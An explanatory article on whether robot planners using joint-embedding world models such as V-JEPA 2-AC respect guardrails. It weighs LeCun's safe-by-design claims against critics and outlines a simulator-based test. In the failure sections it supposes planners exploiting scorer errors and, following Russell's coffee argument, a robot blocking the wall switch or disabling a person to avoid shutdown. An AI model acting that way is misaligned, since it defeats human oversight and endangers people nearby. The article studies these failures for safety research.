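# Testing whether robots that plan with joint-embedding world models stay within their guardrails

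## How these planners work and where a guardrail sits

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next if a robot takes a given action. To plan with one, a robot uses a search procedure to propose many action sequences, has the model predict where each would lead, and acts on the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Joint-embedding world models predict an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the scene, instead of the future camera image. A guardrail is a cost, constraint or filter meant to keep the planner away from forbidden states, such as a gripper touching a hot plate, whatever the task. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who developed the idea while at Meta, and others argue that such planners can be safe by design. Critics expect the search to find action sequences that exploit errors in the model or gaps in the costs.

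### LeCun's architecture

Much of the design goes back to LeCun's (2022) position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which described an agent with six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions, and the actor proposes and improves these sequences. The cost module assigns any state, observed or predicted, a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. The short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task.

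Planning runs as a loop. Perception encodes the current observation as a state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts each resulting state from the one before. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the total, and repeats this until the total is low. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and the loop starts again from a new observation. The same paper also describes a faster mode, in which a trained policy maps the current state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. In that mode, a guardrail in the cost module affects the robot only through whatever the policy learned from earlier plans.

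The cost itself has two parts:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun's examples of what it penalizes are force overloads, low energy reserves, and dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, Meta AI's account of the proposal, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The TC terms are the critic, a trainable module that learns to predict future intrinsic cost so that the planner can account for problems that would occur after the last state it predicts.

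LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost stay immutable, because otherwise the agent might drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, and changes them so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. Even if a guardrail term is fixed, how strongly it constrains the agent therefore depends on whatever sets its weight.

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun separated the task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from the guardrail objective, which consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task objective applies to the final predicted state and the guardrail terms apply to the entire predicted trajectory, so a plan that ends well but passes through a forbidden state should score badly. In his slides, LeCun also put guardrails at every level of a planner that breaks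 large tasks into smaller ones, and noted that a planner in an unpredictable world can prepare for the worst case instead of the average.

### Why the model predicts embeddings

A model that predicts video has to fill in every detail of the next frame, including unpredictable ones such as the exact ripple in a cloth. LeCun gives this as his main reason for abandoning pixel prediction. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids the problem by predicting embeddings instead. An encoder network turns each image into an embedding, which can leave out whatever does not help prediction. A predictor network then computes the next embedding from the current one and an action. Training compares this predicted embedding with the encoder's embedding of the real next image.

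That freedom has a known failure, called collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the predictor is always right and the model is useless. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers mainly prevent collapse either by using an encoder that has already been trained or by training the encoder and predictor together and adding a term that penalises collapse. An encoder can avoid collapse and still omit physical information that planning needs, as *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports. A guardrail that reads only the embedding cannot react to a hazard the embedding leaves out.

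### From V-JEPA 2 to V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is the best-known system of this type. Meta first trained an encoder of up to one billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the embeddings of missing parts of a clip. This stage used no action data, so the resulting model could predict how a video continues but not the effects of a robot's own movements.

A second stage produced V-JEPA 2-AC (action-conditioned). The developers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. They cut the video into four-second clips at four frames a second. The encoder turns each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, or about 360,000 numbers per frame. Seven more numbers give the gripper's position,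 orientation and opening, and an action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next.

The training loss has two terms:

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\lVert \hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\rVert_1\;+\;\lVert P(a_{1:2};s_1,z_1)-z_3\rVert_1$$

*z* is the embedding of a real frame, *ẑ* a predicted embedding, *s* the state of the gripper, *a* an action and *P* the predictor. The double bars with subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The first term trains the predictor to predict the next frame from the true frames before it. The second trains it to predict two steps ahead from its own output, as it must during planning, where small errors build on one another.

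Neither term includes a reward or a label for success or danger. The predictor learned from about 23,000 recordings of successes and failures, with no labels to distinguish them. People steered the arm throughout, so the events a guardrail should prevent are presumably rare in the data, and the model probably predicts them poorly.

Several research groups have released related systems. DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, *DINO-WM*, 2024) trains only a predictor, on top of the frozen image encoder DINOv2, and plans in six families of simulated tasks, from mazes to pushing a block. PLDM (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, 2025) learns its encoder and predictor together and steers a dot through rooms and mazes. JEPA-WM comes from a study by Basile Terver, LeCun and colleagues of what makes this sort of planning succeed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026)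 describes the study's answer as combining action conditioning with prediction in representation space. Like PLDM, LeWorldModel, or LeWM (*LeWorldModel*, 2026), trains everything end to end from pixels, and it relies on an extra training term to prevent collapse.

### The planning problem

At run time the user gives V-JEPA 2-AC a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing in its new place. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into embeddings. The planner then looks for the actions that bring the predicted final embedding closest to the goal embedding. With guardrails of LeCun's kind added, the problem reads:

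$$\min_{a_{1:T}}\;\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert_1\;+\;\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_i(\hat z_t)$$

*T* is the planning horizon, the number of steps the planner predicts ahead, and *z_g* is the goal embedding. Each function *g_i* measures how badly a predicted state violates guardrail *i*, where zero means no violation, and each λ is the weight of that guardrail. Someone has to supply these functions, and an obvious choice is a probe, a small network that learns to estimate a physical quantity, such as the distance to a hot plate, from the embedding.

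The first term is the task cost. It depends only on where a plan ends, so two plans that end in the same place have the same task cost, even if one of them knocks over a glass on the way. The guardrail terms cover the route, but only at the predicted steps. V-JEPA 2-AC allows a single action to move the gripper by up to about 13 centimetres, so an obstacle narrower than that can lie between two predicted states that both look clear.

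### One round of the search

No formula gives the best actions directly, so V-JEPA 2-AC uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples many action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest scores, and samples again around them. Suppose a gripper is at 0 on a ruler and the goal is at 10 centimetres. Each plan has two moves along the ruler, the model predicts perfectly, and the score is the distance left to the goal at the end. CEM starts from a bell curve centred on "no movement" and draws six plans.

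| Plan | First move | Second move | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| B | −3 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −1 | 11 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| F | −4 | −1 | −5 | 15 |

The planner keeps the two lowest-cost plans, C and E, which are called elites. Their average is 4 for both moves, and their spread (standard deviation) is 1 for the first move and 2 for the second. The planner draws the next six samples from a bell curve with this average and spread, so the centre of the search has moved from a plan with cost 10 to one with cost 2. After a few more rounds, the centre settles on two moves that add up to about 10. The pseudo-code in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) follows the same steps for a latent world model and returns the final average as the plan.

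Real searches are much larger. In one timing comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 candidate plans, before each action, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Cosmos, a video-generating model in the same comparison, took four minutes for 800 candidates, so the embedding model checked about 150 times as many plans per second. *LeWorldModel* reports 300 samples and 30 rounds, or 9,000 plans. The number of plans a planner evaluates before it acts is its search budget, and fast predictions make a large budget practical. *LeWorldModel* also notes that, even with a large budget, CEM can settle on a plan that is good but not the best, and that it struggles as the number of action dimensions grows.

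LeCun preferred gradients, which show directly how a small change in each action would change the cost. CEM has done better in practice. When Zhou and colleagues planned once and carried out the whole plan, CEM succeeded in 80% of maze trials and 86% of block-pushing trials, compared with 22% and 28% for gradient descent.

### Replanning

Suppose the search on the ruler ends with two moves of 5 centimetres, but the gripper slips and the first move takes it only to 4. If the robot carried out the rest of the plan, it would stop at 9 instead of 10. A robot that replans discards the second move, takes a new picture, and searches for moves that cover the remaining 6 centimetres. Engineers call this model predictive control. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes LeCun's architecture this way, with a planner that executes only the first step of the best-scoring plan and then plans again.

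With replanning, DINO-WM's success rate rose from 80% to 98% in the maze and from 74% to 96% in a task where the agent has to find the door in a wall, but only from 86% to 90% in block pushing. Replanning helps less with guardrails because it corrects the model's errors only after the robot has moved. The robot can recover if its gripper stops one centimetre short of a cup, but if the first step of a plan touches the hot plate, the robot has already broken the guardrail by the time it gets a new picture.

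### Penalty, hard constraint, filter

A guardrail can be a penalty in the planner's cost function, a hard constraint on which plans the search may keep, or a filter that checks the finished plan, and each type fails in a different way.

The formula above describes a penalty, and so do LeCun's slides, where the planner minimises task and guardrail objectives together. A penalty has a price, and a large enough task gain can pay it. Suppose a hot plate lies between the gripper and the goal. Within the planning horizon, a detour around the plate ends 3 units of embedding distance short of the goal, while the direct route ends 0.5 short and passes over the plate for two steps, each with a violation of 1. With λ = 1 the detour costs 3 and the direct route costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the planner crosses the plate. With λ = 2 the direct route costs 4.5 and the planner takes the detour. Now give the robot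 a different goal, for which the detour ends 6 units short and the direct route still only 0.5. The weight is the same, the costs are 6 and 4.5, and the gripper goes over the plate again. In general the forbidden plan wins whenever

$$\text{task gain} > \lambda \times \text{total violation}$$

Raising λ to 100 would fix all three cases, since the direct route would then have a cost of 200.5. But every probe has some noise. If it reports a violation of 0.03 at each of five harmless steps on the original detour, the false alarms raise that plan's cost from 3 to 18. Staying still has a cost of only 10, because the goal is 10 units away and there are no alarms, so the robot stays where it is and does no work.

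The weight is harder to choose because the distance between embeddings has no physical unit, such as centimetres, and does not necessarily track progress on the task. Hu and colleagues observe that success in moving an object depends on its position and orientation, which the latent cost may not reflect. In the planner of *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), each of 256 image patches contributes to a single number, so a change in the background can affect the cost as much as a change in the relevant object. A weight that is high enough for one goal picture may therefore be too low for the next.

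A hard constraint can't be traded off against progress toward the goal. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a constrained version of CEM in which a plan can join the elites only if its predicted safety cost stays below a fixed limit. In the hot-plate example, this excludes the direct route however close to the goal it ends. The designer still has to decide what the robot does when every sampled plan breaks the limit. Averaging the elites can also produce an unsafe plan. If one elite plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs straight into it. Later rounds will usually settle on one side, but a careful implementation checks the average before the robot moves.

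The larger weakness, as the same paper points out, is that constrained CEM treats its estimates as exact. If the predictor places the gripper beside the plate when it would really be above it, the predicted violation is zero, so the plan passes the constraint and incurs no penalty, whatever the penalty weight. The paper's own method, SPOWL, reduces the problem by adjusting the limit as it goes, using current estimates of safety cost, but it still relies on learned estimates.

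A safety filter checks the action proposed by the search without changing the search itself, and either lets the action through or replaces it with a safe fallback such as stopping. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) builds one for a latent world model and explains why the filter cannot take a probe's reading at face value. The reading contains errors from both the predicted embeddings and the probe itself, and near the edge of the permitted region, a reading that overestimates safety can make an unsafe manoeuvre look acceptable.

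To allow for error in the probe's prediction, the filter subtracts a margin from the predicted clearance. Conformal calibration uses held-out cases to set this margin so that the error exceeds it with at most a chosen probability. For example, suppose the gripper must stay at least 2 centimetres from the plate and the probe predicts a clearance of 3 centimetres. If the probe overestimated the clearance by at most 1.5 centimetres in 95% of held-out runs, the filter subtracts 1.5 from 3 and rejects the plan because the remaining 1.5 centimetres is less than the required 2.

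The guarantee in *JEPA-Shield* assumes that the robot starts with a safe backup plan, that the check errs on the cautious side, and that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that they arise in the same way. It covers the ends of blocks of actions over a limited horizon, not every moment in between. Exchangeability is the delicate assumption because a search selects plans whose predictions look good, so calibration on ordinary robot movements may be a poor guide to the plans that reach the filter. Calibrating on plans from the same search, with the same budget, is a better match.

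A guardrail can also combine these forms. According to *JEPA-Shield*, SLS² calibrates errors in both the predicted motion and the predicted constraint, and carries the resulting uncertainty through the search, which builds a safety margin into its constraint.

### What the released planners contain

V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and PLDM were published without a guardrail. V-JEPA 2-AC plans by minimizing only the distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal embedding. It has no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. The only restriction on its search is a cap on the size of each move, which the developers imposed because large moves were rare in the training data. This hard constraint applies to actions, so it would allow a small move into a person's hand as readily as one into free space.

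DINO-WM minimises the squared distance between the final predicted embedding and the goal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work add terms to the planning objective to improve performance. PLDM sums the distance to the goal over all predicted steps, so it scores the route, but only for closeness to the goal. It also uses a different sampling planner, MPPI, which averages all the samples, giving more weight to those that score better, instead of keeping only a fixed number of the best.

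Sobal and colleagues, who developed PLDM, ran one experiment that resembles a guardrail test. They flipped the sign of the cost, so that the planner maximised its distance from a given state, and had a second agent chase the one it controlled. An episode counted as a success if the planner's agent stayed at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. Without retraining, PLDM evaded the chaser better than HILP, the method they compared it with. A planner of this type can therefore act on an instruction to avoid something. But avoidance was the agent's whole task, so it had nothing to gain by coming closer. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a goal lies on the far side of the thing to avoid, where reaching the goal can outweigh the penalty.

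Safety can be built into planning with a learned latent model. SPOWL did this in 2025 with a model that also predicts rewards, and several 2026 papers, including *JEPA-Shield*, do it with JEPA-style models. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* trains an extra output that reads physical quantities from the embedding, and the planner can use it to follow explicit rules if someone has written them. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* pairs a JEPA with a dynamics network that has a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. But its encoder takes a list of state variables, while V-JEPA 2-AC has to work from a single uncalibrated camera. Anyone who wants to test a guardrail on V-JEPA 2-AC has to build it first, starting with a function that recognises the forbidden state in the 360,000 numbers of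 its embedding.

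## What each side predicts

Suppose V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm at a kitchen counter, with a camera above it. The goal picture shows a full mug of coffee on the table. A hot plate lies between the coffee machine and the table, and the engineers have written one guardrail, which requires the gripper to stay at least 2 centimetres from the plate. A person works in the same kitchen and can stop the arm with a switch on the wall. LeCun expects the arm to keep its distance because its architecture prevents it from doing anything else. His critics expect the system's search for a plan to find ways around the guardrail.

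### LeCun's case

LeCun starts from a flaw he sees in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In his Harvard slides, he reasons that if each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it underestimates the accuracy of a model that can correct its own mistakes.

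Developers mostly steer language models by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or ratings of good behaviour. LeCun regards fine-tuning as a soft constraint that makes dangerous outputs less likely but can't rule them out, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese report on an interview with him. He wants a system that optimises its objective when it acts and discards every plan that breaks a safety constraint. In the kitchen, the planner would reject any plan that takes the gripper over the plate, then compare where the remaining plans leave the mug.

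In a Paris talk in February 2025, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". The blog post *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of the talk. He went further a year later in a reply to Yoshua Bengio, who had argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. LeCun answered that a system without an objective can do nothing useful. He wrote that "by construction" the system must fulfil its goal and abide by its guardrails. The blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his post.

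LeCun's company, AMI Labs, describes world models that let a system plan actions "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". "Subject to" is the wording used for a hard constraint, but the Harvard slides describe a penalty, which a large enough task gain can outweigh. Only a hard constraint matches the word "must", so a fair test of his strongest claim should include one.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 exchange in which LeCun explains his views on self-preservation most fully. It began with an article in which LeCun and Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, wrote that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so the task alone gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun replied that this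 reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He also argued that such subgoals are much weaker than hard-wired drives, that they are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add terms later. He is therefore claiming that a lasting drive to survive has to come from a designer and that a designer can suppress a temporary one, not that robots will never resist being switched off.

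Some of the terms he has in mind are very simple. Crest Africa reports that he gave "don't run people over" as an example and compared such hard-wired objectives to animal instincts.

In an interview reported by 鉅亨網, LeCun accepts that engineers may get the cost function wrong and that the world model may predict badly, but he considers these failures debuggable and verifiable. He has a point, because after an accident an engineer can replay the plan, compare each predicted state with the camera recording, and check what the guardrail computed at each step. He made a similar argument in Seoul in October 2026. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, which better architecture and engineering can control. The headline of Forlini's article from that month, *AI 'godfather' Yann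 LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), indicates how confident he is.

### The critics' case

The most detailed reply to LeCun's 2022 paper is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. Byrnes points out that LeCun says little about how to write the intrinsic cost, so he supplies a plausible method. People rate video frames for things like whether someone nearby is in pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, then freeze it and install it as part of the cost.

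Two learned parts must then give sensible outputs in situations unlike their training data. The scoring network must score scenes that nobody rated, and the critic, which estimates future cost, must evaluate plans unlike any the system has tried. Byrnes's main point is that the planner steers toward these situations rather than meeting them at random, because a search for high scores is also, in effect, a search for the scorer's mistakes. In his example, an AI that scores well by watching films of happy people starts editing its own films and finds that certain textures raise the score far above what any real scene would.

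Byrnes's example doesn't exactly fit LeCun's design, because LeCun's cost module takes the estimated or predicted state of the world as input, not raw video. Some guardrails also don't need a learned scorer. For example, a thermometer on the gripper measures heat without one. But a thermometer gives only the current temperature, and planning requires an estimate of how hot the gripper would be after three more moves. For V-JEPA 2-AC, that estimate would almost certainly come from a trained probe, and Byrnes's argument applies to that probe.

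Bengio made a related point in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. LeCun had suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which tries to tell real images from those a generator produces. Bengio answered that learned critics tend to be biased, and that optimising a generator against a fixed discriminator does not work. A planner searching against a fixed guardrail is in a similar position, but with far less optimisation. A generator goes through long training, while V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates a few thousand plans before it moves. Experiments would have to show whether that is enough to find the guardrail's errors.

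Russell's coffee argument has a simple mathematical form. Say that delivering the coffee is worth *R*, that the person will switch the robot off along the way with probability *q*, and that the robot can press a button that disables the person. Pressing it raises the chance of delivery from 1 − *q* to 1, which is worth *qR*. With nothing else in the objective, the best plan presses the button however small *q* is. Now add a guardrail term that charges λ for pressing:

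$$\text{the best plan presses the button only if } qR>\lambda$$

One simple term with a large enough λ removes the behaviour, as LeCun says, but the behaviour appears if nobody writes that term, as Russell says. The remaining disagreement is about buttons the designers didn't think of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to add each one to the objective. Zador thought the dangerous plan was a freak solution, like solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, and that a robot would be unlikely to settle on it. Researchers have since proved theorems about when optimal plans tend to keep options open, but Zador's objection is about which plans a real search finds, which experiments can check.

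Bengio would rather not give the most capable systems goals at all. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world instead of acting in it, which could also serve as a monitor and guardrail for systems that do act. By January 2026 he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals (Fortune, 2026). As evidence of the danger, the abstract of Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* cites observations that deception and self-preservation become more common as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning. These observations don't count directly against LeCun, who also considers language models unsafe but blames their imitation of the people who wrote their training text. Testing a planner trained on robot video, without such text, would separate the two explanations.

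In the kitchen, a Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed plan burns someone, and block the plan if the estimate is too high. Because this safety filter has its own model of the world, it could catch a hazard that the planner's encoder leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, likewise notes that a model used to evaluate plans provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system under evaluation.

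*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, calls for a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. LeCun's design already has counterparts to the model and the specification but lacks a verifier. Sampling 8,000 plans covers only those 8,000 predictions, whereas a verifier would have to prove that the gripper stays clear of the plate under every slip and delay the model allows. The proof would still be only as good as the model and the specification, so it wouldn't cover slipping mugs if the model left them out.

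### What an experiment could refute

"By construction" can mean two things. If *g* is the violation the guardrail computes for a predicted state *ẑ*, and *h* is the actual violation in the true state *x*, then the planner enforces the condition on the left, while the person in the kitchen needs the one on the right:

$$g(\hat z_t)=0\ \text{for all } t \qquad\qquad h(x_t)=0\ \text{for all } t$$

A planner with a hard constraint always satisfies the left-hand condition, provided it checks the final plan and stops when no plan passes. No experiment can refute this, so a log with zero predicted violations is not evidence of safety. Experiments can test whether the right-hand condition also holds, by counting the runs in which the planner predicted no violation but the gripper still came within 2 centimetres of the plate. Neither side gives a number for how often this should happen, so the tester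 has to choose a threshold before the first run.

LeCun calls the failures debuggable, while Byrnes says that engineers couldn't simply patch this kind of problem even with a reproducible test case. In a second experiment to test this, engineers would find a failure, correct the guardrail or retrain the model, and run the same search in kitchens they haven't used before. Violations should become rarer with each repair if LeCun is right, but the rate should barely fall if Byrnes is right, because the search would find other errors.

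In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, both sides argued about this using Facebook as the example. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks once the problems became clear, and took this as proof that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook had already installed the wrong objective on a system that reached billions of people. For the robot, the disagreement is about whether engineers will find the failure in simulation or only after someone is burned.

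LeCun's position on repairs needs some interpretation. In 2019 he wanted a way to change objectives quickly, but his 2022 paper makes the intrinsic cost immutable. The two positions are compatible if engineers can replace the cost between versions and nothing can alter it while the robot runs. The repair experiment should follow that rule.

### Where the guardrail can fail

The simplest failure is that nobody specified the hazard. Suppose a wine glass stands near the edge of the counter, but the engineers thought only of the hot plate. The robot sweeps the glass onto the floor on its way to the table, even though every part of the system works as intended.

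The encoder can also omit information about the hazard. Suppose the plate is a flat glass hob that looks the same hot or cold, except for a small red lamp that goes on and off with the thermostat. AMI Labs says its models ignore unpredictable details, and the lamp may be unpredictable from one camera frame to the next. If the embedding omits the lamp, a guardrail that should apply only to a hot plate has no way to distinguish it from a cold one. Wang and colleagues make the general point that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system needs to choose a safe action. It is not known whether V-JEPA 2's encoder would keep the lamp, though its embeddings are large enough to include it.

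The predictor can also be wrong. The embedding may record the mug, the plate and the lamp correctly, but if the training data contained few full mugs, the model may wrongly predict that the gripper will hold this one steady. The mug then slips, the arm swings as the load shifts, and the gripper touches the plate. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a hidden obstacle drops out of the robot's internal state and the model predicts a clear path. In the kitchen, that obstacle could be a hand behind a saucepan.

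Even a correct prediction doesn't help if the cost function evaluates it wrongly. Engineers would probably train the distance probe on embeddings of real images and then apply it to the predictor's embeddings, which are slightly different. The probe may then output 4 centimetres when the predicted state has the gripper 1 centimetre from the plate. A better predictor won't necessarily fix this, because the error is in the probe.

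The search makes these errors matter more. Suppose the quickest way to the table crosses the plate, so that any crossing the guardrail fails to detect will beat every safe plan. Suppose also that the guardrail misses one crossing in a thousand, independently for each plan. If the search tries *N* crossing plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

or 1% for 10 plans, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. This is LeCun's formula for language models with plans in place of tokens, and it has the same weakness. Errors on similar plans are usually related, so a thousand nearly identical crossings don't give the guardrail a thousand separate chances to fail. The real curve should rise more slowly. On the other hand, CEM may draw its next samples around a plan that got through, and so find more like it. To keep the risk at 1% with 1,000 crossing plans, the engineers would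 have to reduce the miss rate to about one in 100,000. More search is therefore safe only if the model and the guardrail improve quickly enough to keep up.

LeCun's side has a possible answer to this. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. A planner with that ability could reject any plan near the plate whose outcome it can't predict with confidence. But LeCun's advice about uncertain actions, given while discussing curiosity and science, is to try them and learn from the result. A robot carrying hot coffee needs to avoid such actions instead, the rule Bengio favoured in 2019. The reliability estimate would also be learned, so a search could still find plans about which the model is confident and wrong.

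Finally, a robot can cause harm in a way that no guardrail covers, even when the engineers knew about the hazard. For example, the gripper might stay 2 centimetres from the plate, as required, but push a tea towel onto it and start a fire. Or the planner might have learned that people sometimes stop the arm halfway, and the plan that scores best might begin by sliding a tall pan in front of the wall switch. This second case is an example of Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people from switching it off. It requires a predictor that has learned what the switch does and a planning horizon long enough for the extra move to improve the plan's score, and today's systems may have neither.

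### The predictions side by side

The table below shows how violations from each failure should change as designers enlarge the search, lengthen the planning horizon or improve the world model. For the search itself, the table uses the gap between the guardrail's error on the plan the robot carries out and its average error on randomly drawn plans. "S" marks a prediction someone has stated in general terms, though not about this kitchen, and "I" marks one inferred from the argument. *Towards Safe World Models* takes no side between LeCun and his critics, but the critics' rows include its statements on optimistic predictions and accumulating errors because they support the critics' case.

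The two sides disagree most about routes the guardrails don't cover. On those routes, the critics expect a better world model to make the robot more dangerous, because a planner can't gain from blocking a switch until the model predicts what the switch does.

| Failure | Side | More search | Longer horizon | Better world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified the hazard (wine glass) | LeCun | Little change (I) | Little change (I) | Little change until engineers add a term, which fixes it (S) |
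| | Critics | Rise if the glass is on the cheapest route (I) | Rise, with more unlisted objects in reach (I) | No improvement (I) |
| The encoder omits it (hob lamp) | LeCun | Little change (I) | Little change (I) | Fall as embeddings improve (I) |
| | Critics | Little change (I) | Little change (I) | Fall only if training preserves the lamp (I) |
| The predictor is wrong (slipping mug) | LeCun | Little change (I) | Small rise, limited by replanning (I) | Fall as engineers find and fix errors (S) |
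| | Critics | Rise, because search favours optimistic predictions (S) | Rise as errors accumulate (S) | Fall for common events, less for rare ones (I) |
| The cost misreads the state (1 cm read as 4) | LeCun | Little change (I) | Little change (I) | Little change until engineers correct the cost (S) |
| | Critics | Rise as search finds states that fool the scorer (S) | Rise as predicted states become less familiar (I) | Little change, since the scorer is at fault (I) |
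| The search selects errors | LeCun | Gap stays small (I) | Gap stays small (I) | Gap closes (I) |
| | Critics | Gap widens (S) | Gap widens (I) | Gap narrows unless search grows faster (I) |
| No guardrail covers the route (towel, blocked switch) | LeCun | Rare, and a simple term prevents it (S) | Any self-preservation ends with the task (S) | Fall, as engineers can foresee more (I) |
| | Critics | Rise as search finds more routes (I) | Rise once the extra moves pay off (I) | Rise with planning ability (S) |

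## Building a simulation where the truth is known

To find out why a gripper touched the hot plate, a tester has to know what the robot's other plans would have done. V-JEPA 2-AC compares about 8,000 plans before each action, and a real arm can carry out only one of them. At ten seconds each, running all 8,000 would take 22 hours, and someone would have to return the mug and the gripper to exactly the same position after every run. Some runs would also burn someone. In a simulator, the tester can safely save the state of the kitchen, run each plan, count the violations and restore the saved state.

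Wang and colleagues use the term "evaluation oracle" for whatever determines whether a plan was actually safe. Sensors on a real robot could serve as the oracle, but they are expensive and seldom capture rare hazards. Human raters disagree with one another, and learned classifiers make errors. A simulator computes the answer from a known state, even for plans the robot never chose.

### What the simulator has to provide

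The tester must be able to read and restore the full state, including what a camera image doesn't show. Two kitchens can look identical while the gripper is moving in one and stationary in the other, and the same plan will then end differently. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore restored velocities and contacts as well as positions before running each alternative plan. A simple check is to restore a state twice, run the same actions and compare the results. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) left the block-pushing task PushT out of a similar experiment because the simulator's physics confounded the comparison.

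Hazards must be conditions on this true state, such as a gripper less than 2 centimetres from the plate. If the tester defined hazards through the embedding, the guardrail and the count could both miss a violation that the embedding doesn't capture. The tester should check for violations at every simulator step. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) points out that DINO-WM and LeWM predict only one embedding for every five actions. A gripper can therefore clip the corner of a forbidden zone between two predictions. The count should also include hazards the guardrail doesn't cover, because a tester who checks only the plate will miss a broken wine glass.

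The simulation's images must be close enough to the training images for the encoder to handle them. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) reports that LeWM's success rate in PushT fell from 50.8% to 6% when only the background colour changed. A tester who paints a red square on the table to mark a hazard may cause a similar failure and mistake it for a weak guardrail. It is safer to leave the hazard unpainted at first. A rule such as "keep the gripper out of this square" depends only on the gripper's position, which the ordinary image already shows. Painted hazards can be added later as a separate test of the encoder.

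The shortest route to the goal must cross the hazard, because avoiding the plate doesn't show that the guardrail works if the planner would have avoided it anyway. The tester can run the planner without a guardrail to confirm that it usually crosses the plate. There must also be a safe detour that the planner can find. Otherwise the robot can only stop or break the rule, and a low violation rate may just mean that it is bad at the task.

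Finally, the tester needs to vary the planning horizon and the distance to the goal separately. LeWM's plans usually cover 25 simulator steps. If the hazard is 40 steps away, the planner chooses a route before it can predict the violation, although replanning may still let the robot turn back before it reaches the hazard. A planner with a 50-step horizon could predict the violation from the start, but its predictions would have more steps in which to go wrong.

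### Candidate environments

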